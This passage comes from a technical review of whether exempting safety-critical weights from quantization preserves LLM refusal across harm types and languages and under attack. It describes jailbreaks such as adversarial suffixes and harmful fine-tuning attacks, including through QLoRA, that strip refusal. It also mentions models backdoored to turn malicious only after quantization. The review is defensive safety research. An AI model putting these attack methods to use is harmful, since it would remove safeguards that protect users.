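Nobody seems to have directly tested whether exempting weights chosen with one kind of harmful request protects refusal of another kind. Lists of safety-critical weights drawn from different prompts overlap far more than they would by chance, but many of the shared weights also matter for ordinary writing. In at least some models, some of the weights and neurons behind refusal appear to serve several languages. An engineer should expect exemption to preserve at most the original model's resistance to attacks, which may be poor.

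### Lists from ten sets of prompts

Li and colleagues examined how much a list of safety-critical weights depends on the harmful requests used to find it. They reason that if refusal depends on a fixed region of the model, any reasonable set of harmful requests should yield that region. Earlier studies had mostly checked that changing the region affects safety but not other abilities.

They compared four methods, which work at different scales:

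- SNIP and Wanda, which they count as one method, rank individual weights.
- SafeNeuron ranks whole rows or columns of a matrix and keeps those that score highly on every harmful request in a set.
- NLSR ranks the weights of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on trained during fine-tuning, and keeps the largest 20%.
- SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

For the first three methods, they used the original developers' harmful prompts and nine further samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection that covers many kinds of harm. Each set for SNIP and Wanda had 128 requests paired with refusals. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 13 billion weights. The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of items on all ten lists divided by the number on any of them:

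| Method | IoU of the ten lists | IoU without general-purpose items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues made another list from ordinary instructions and removed its weights from all ten lists. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also reflect differences in list length. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SNIP's IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%, and Wanda's rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Wanda's lists probably agree more because its score depends less on the text.

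SafeLayer has no IoU because Li and colleagues couldn't identify a definite block of layers with it. Its first stage worked on all ten sets of harmful requests, showing that the model's activations began to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the middle layers. The second stage scales the weights in a growing run of layers to find where refusals of harmless requests peak. In Llama-2, refusals peaked at several layers between the 16th and the 29th, and the pattern changed with the set of requests.

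### What the overlap means

An IoU of 0.29 is far higher than random lists would score. Two lists that each contain a random 1% of the weights would share 0.01% of the weights and cover 1.99% between them, for an IoU of 0.005. With ten such lists, almost certainly no weight would appear in all ten.

A ten-way IoU is also a strict measure. A weight that misses the cutoff on one list no longer counts as common, while a weight that makes the cutoff on only one list still enlarges the total. Suppose each list holds 100 weights, of which 80 are on every list and 20 are on no other. Any two lists are 80% identical, but the ten-way IoU is only

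80 / (80 + 10 · 20) = 0.29

This is the most favourable reading of SNIP's result for the top 1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even the least favourable one leaves a good deal in common. Any two of the lists must have an IoU of at least 0.29, because ignoring the other eight can only add to the common weights and shrink the total. If two lists of equal length have an IoU of J, the share of one that also appears on the other is

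2J / (1 + J)

With J at 0.29, a list scored on one of the ten sets contains at least 45% of the top 1% for any other set. For Wanda, the minimum is 73%.

The same arithmetic limits how many weights the ten SNIP lists cover together. In the example above, they cover 280 weights, or 2.8 times the length of one list, and no other arrangement with the same IoU covers more. An engineer who doesn't know which harmful requests users will send could therefore protect every weight that appears on at least one of the ten lists, which is at most 2.8% of the model. With SpQR's storage format, this would add at most 0.9 bits per weight, compared with 0.32 for a single 1% list. That much extra storage is manageable, though it is nearly as much as giving every weight a fifth bit.

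But nine of the ten sets came from the same collection, so most of the comparisons only test whether a new sample of similar requests gives a similar list. Li and colleagues showed how much the source matters by adding the sets one at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the general-purpose neurons removed. The IoU fell by only 3.3% when the last set added was another sample from the shared collection, but by 23.7% when it was the original developers' set, which came from elsewhere. Lists from ten unrelated sources would probably have overlapped less, so protecting every list in full would have meant exempting more weights.

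Some of the overlap has little to do with refusal. In Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 52% of the top 5% of weights for refusal were also in the top 5% for ordinary instructions. For lists of the same length, Li and colleagues' IoU of 0.36 means that any two refusal lists share at least 53% of their weights. They probably share well over 53%, but the IoU alone doesn't establish that refusal data from another source is much better than no refusal data.

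The drop in the last column of the table supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues removed the top 1% of general-purpose weights from the Llama-2-7B-Chat lists, the IoU for the top 1% fell from 0.29 to 0.20 with SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.31 with Wanda. Removing a random sample of the listed weights would have left the IoU about the same. It fell because a disproportionate number of the removed weights were on all ten lists. The refusal-specific weights that a safety list adds to an ordinary quantizer's protection are therefore the ones that vary most from one set of prompts to another.

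Protection could still work on new prompts even if the lists overlapped little. A weight that ranks just inside the top 1% on one set of prompts and just outside it on another counts as a disagreement, although its score has barely changed. The highest-ranked weights may be the same on every list and account for most of the benefit. Two different lists could also work equally well if protecting the weights on either one removes enough of the rounding error that matters. Li and colleagues compared only the lists and didn't protect the listed weights or measure refusal after quantization. They describe their results as a check on the consistency of the methods, not as a refutation of what those methods have achieved.

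### Lists from a single kind of harm

Li and colleagues also built sets that each contained only one kind of harmful request. For SNIP and Wanda, they used five kinds: cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. They measured how similar two sets were in meaning by comparing their average embeddings (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning).

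The lists of weights overlapped more for harms that were closer in meaning, with a correlation of 0.51 to 0.77 across models and cutoffs. If this holds generally, a list scored on requests about drugs would probably cover the weights for a closely related harm better than those for a remote one. That would be a reason to score weights on as wide a mixture of harms as possible.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Five categories give only ten pairs, and each category appears in four of them, so the pairs aren't independent. SNIP's correlations on Llama-2-7B-Chat weren't statistically significant even when the pairs were treated as independent, though those on the 13B model and all of Wanda's were. SafeNeuron's lists, which came from twelve categories, hardly followed the meaning of the requests, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron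 may depend more on patterns inside the model. Its rule of keeping only neurons that score highly on every request might also remove topic-specific ones.

### Safety and general ability in the same directions

Work on fine-tuning gives another reason to doubt that refusal has its own region. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a "safety subspace" in five Llama and Qwen models. A subspace is a set of directions, each of which is a pattern of changes across many weights. To find candidates, they subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its chat version and extracted the directions of greatest change.

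They then fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers or on a mixture, and kept only the part of each change that lay along the candidate directions. These directions tended to strengthen both mathematical ability and harmful behaviour, whereas directions specific to safety should have affected harmful behaviour much more. For example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B began with 47% accuracy in mathematics and a harmfulness score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on the mixture, the version that kept the leading half of the directions reached 55% and 1.80, while a version that kept the same number of random directions reached 52% and 1.68. The leading directions raised both measures slightly more than the random ones did.

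Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the changes from different kinds of training. In the chat models, the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training, although harmful training might be expected to alter the same directions as the original alignment, which it partly undoes. They conclude that the leading directions are the ones in which any training has a large effect.

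This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that deleting certain individual weights harmed refusal much more than general ability. A few weights can matter more to refusal than to other tasks even if no direction serves refusal alone. Shared directions are a smaller problem for exemption than for defences that try to filter harmful changes out of a fine-tuned model. Filtering out a shared direction removes useful learning along with the harm, whereas keeping a shared weight in 16-bit helps both refusal and ordinary writing. The result adds to the earlier case against subtracting general importance from a refusal score.

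*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that safety neurons are sparse and consistent across trials, and that they overlap heavily with the neurons for helpfulness. The first finding appears to disagree with Li and colleagues, but the two papers' results would be compatible if the stable part of a safety list is largely general-purpose.

### From English to other languages

The decisive test would score weights on one harm category or language, keep the top-scoring weights in 16-bit, quantize the rest, and measure refusal on a different category or language. No such test seems to have been published. Al Hakim and colleagues came closest. They scored weights on English requests from AdvBench, then measured refusal on other English prompts and in Korean and Arabic. But they protected 60% of the weights, and even a random selection of that size would include about 60% of the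 weights on any other list. They also didn't score weights on Korean or Arabic requests for comparison, and exemption can't explain the largest gains they report.

A list of safety-critical weights scored on English refusals could miss weights that matter in Korean, because a weight's gradient depends on the input it multiplies. If that input is close to zero whenever the model reads English, the weight's score will also be close to zero, however much the weight contributes to understanding a Korean request. Such weights can affect refusals because a model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse, and part of that recognition is specific to the language.

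Other evidence suggests that much of a model's safety mechanism is shared across many languages. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples in a single language. Both models then produced much more harmful content in all nine languages tested, including Arabic, Bengali and Tagalog, while still answering ordinary multiple-choice questions in several languages.

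To locate the weights responsible, they multiplied each weight's gradient by the distance that fine-tuning had moved it:

score = |g · (w_tuned − w)|

This score has the same form as SNIP and the rounding score. Poppi and colleagues then copied only the top-scoring 20% of weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which was enough to break refusal in all the languages. They infer that safety information is largely independent of language.

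Their result is encouraging for an English list, but it concerns the weights through which training can break refusal. Rounding moves different weights by different amounts, so the weights whose rounding does the most damage may not be the ones that matter most in training. A list covering a fifth of the model is also a lot to protect, and the experiment doesn't show whether a 1% list would carry over equally well.

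*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies safety neurons separately for each language, checks that they affect refusal, and then selects those that each language shares with English. To improve refusal in languages with less training data, the method trains only the English safety neurons, so that requests in other languages come to use more of them. This implies that such requests previously used only some of them. Choosing which weights to exempt by scoring them on English prompts would protect the shared neurons but could miss others that a language relies on.

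*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which the safety neurons common to high- and low-resource languages made up less than 0.3% of all neurons. If storing those neurons in 16-bit were enough to preserve refusal in every language, it would take very little extra memory. The paper also cites a finding that a refusal direction extracted from English activations works in 14 languages. Its own results limit both claims, because refusal was universal across languages only in models that represent safety and language fairly separately. In other models, editing safety-related weights also affected which language the model used. The overlap between languages peaked in the middle layers, which weren't the layers with the strongest safety signals. A list of safety-critical weights identified with English prompts might therefore transfer well in one model and poorly in another,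 so an engineer would have to test refusal in each language the product supports.

### Attacks

Exempting every weight would leave the original model unchanged, so any jailbreak that works on the original should also work on a perfectly protected copy. In Chen and colleagues' sampling test, for example, the protected 4-bit Llama nearly matched the original, and both complied with up to about 30% of harmful requests.

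Chen and colleagues also tested 8-bit protected builds. The Llama build had a lower attack success rate than the original model in all six sampling settings, by about 2 points on average. The Gemma build's rate was almost the same as its original's. Restoring weights can't explain the Llama improvement, just as it can't explain the Korean and Arabic results.

Changing how a model picks its next token is a mild form of attack because it requires no knowledge of the model being attacked. Al Hakim and colleagues also varied the sampling settings, but they acknowledge that they didn't test advanced jailbreaks or adaptive ones, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt in response to how the target model behaves. Neither study reports an adaptive attack against a model with exempt weights.

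Attacks prepared on the original model can make a compressed copy look safer than it is. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest refusal scores, the model became slightly more resistant to altered sampling, but its resistance to adversarial suffixes rose and fell irregularly. They had prepared the suffixes for the unmodified model, and they suggest that the suffixes may have worked differently on the modified one. The same could happen with quantization. If a fixed suffix fails against a 4-bit build, refusal may have improved, or the suffix may have failed only because the weights changed. An attacker with access to the 4-bit build could prepare a new suffix for it.

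The refusal data may also leave out the behaviour that attacks target. AdvBench consists of plainly worded requests, which the model normally refuses from the first word. Resisting a jailbreak can require recognising a disguised request or, as in Kaya's forced-start test, stopping a reply that has already begun to comply. Weights that matter only for those tasks would score low on plain refusals. The single-category results make this more plausible, since they suggest that SNIP and Wanda lists change with the content of the requests. An engineer could add successful refusals of jailbreak prompts to the scoring data, though the resulting list might then protect better against known jailbreaks than new ones.

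Chen and colleagues cite work in which attackers prepared models to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. Choosing which weights to protect using refusal data offers no particular protection against this, because the attacker could rely on weights that have little to do with ordinary refusals. The risk applies mainly to models from untrusted sources, and testing the low-bit model would be a more direct safeguard than testing the 16-bit version.

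### Freezing weights during later fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about whether safety-critical weights can protect a model during later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training examples are harmless, so one proposed defence is to freeze the safety-critical weights and train only the others.

Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with small numbers of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate on plainly worded requests after fine-tuning:

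| Safety-critical weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% of the model | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the model cut the rate by more than half with 10 examples but made little difference with 100. The benefit at 10 examples may not depend on which weights were frozen, since fixing any two thirds of the weights leaves the model less room to change. The table has no comparison with freezing an equal number of random weights.

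Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. Poppi and colleagues report further evidence for this explanation. By contrast, according to Li and colleagues' review, two papers from 2025 found that freezing the regions they had identified preserved safety during fine-tuning without harming performance on the new task. These are the SafeNeuron paper, by Zhao and colleagues, and the SafeLayer paper, by a different group also led by a researcher named Li. The ESI experiment by Qi and colleagues, described earlier, also favours protection.

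The disagreement may come from what each group froze. Freezing scattered weights leaves others in every row of every matrix free to change, and training can use those to produce almost any output. Freezing a whole neuron or a block of layers prevents this within the frozen part, although other layers can still change. The number of frozen weights probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Wei and colleagues froze up to 67% of them. The groups also used different models and training data, which a direct comparison would have to hold fixed. Li and colleagues failed to locate SafeLayer's block consistently, but freezing a roughly chosen block could still help.

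For compression, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because freezing and 16-bit storage protect against different things. Freezing stops training from changing a weight. Storing a weight in 16-bit stops the quantizer from rounding it, but later training can still move it anywhere. The four example weights show the difference. With the same inputs as before, rounding all four changes their output from 0.75 to −0.20. Suppose −0.11 stays fixed:

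| What happens to the other three weights | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.70 |
| Training lowers each by about 0.32 | −0.20 |

Rounding the other three weights does little harm because the errors are small and aren't directed towards any particular output. Training adjusts the weights together towards a goal, so it can compensate for the frozen one. Exempting weights from quantization could therefore preserve refusal even if freezing the same weights during fine-tuning doesn't. Successful freezing wouldn't show that exemption works either, because quantizing other weights may damage refusal.

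Fine-tuning a compressed model does not always change its stored weights. QLoRA, a popular method, leaves the quantized weights fixed and trains a small adapter on top of them. In Chen and colleagues' tests of 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 42.3% after QLoRA with ten ordinary conversations and 85.3% with ten harmful examples. Because this training leaves the stored weights unchanged, keeping some of them in 16-bit would not stop a similar attack.

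The order of fine-tuning and quantization also matters. If fine-tuning comes first and creates new pathways, the weights responsible for refusal may no longer be the ones that scored highest in the original chat model. Before compressing a fine-tuned model, an engineer should check that it still refuses harmful requests, and then compute the importance scores on it.
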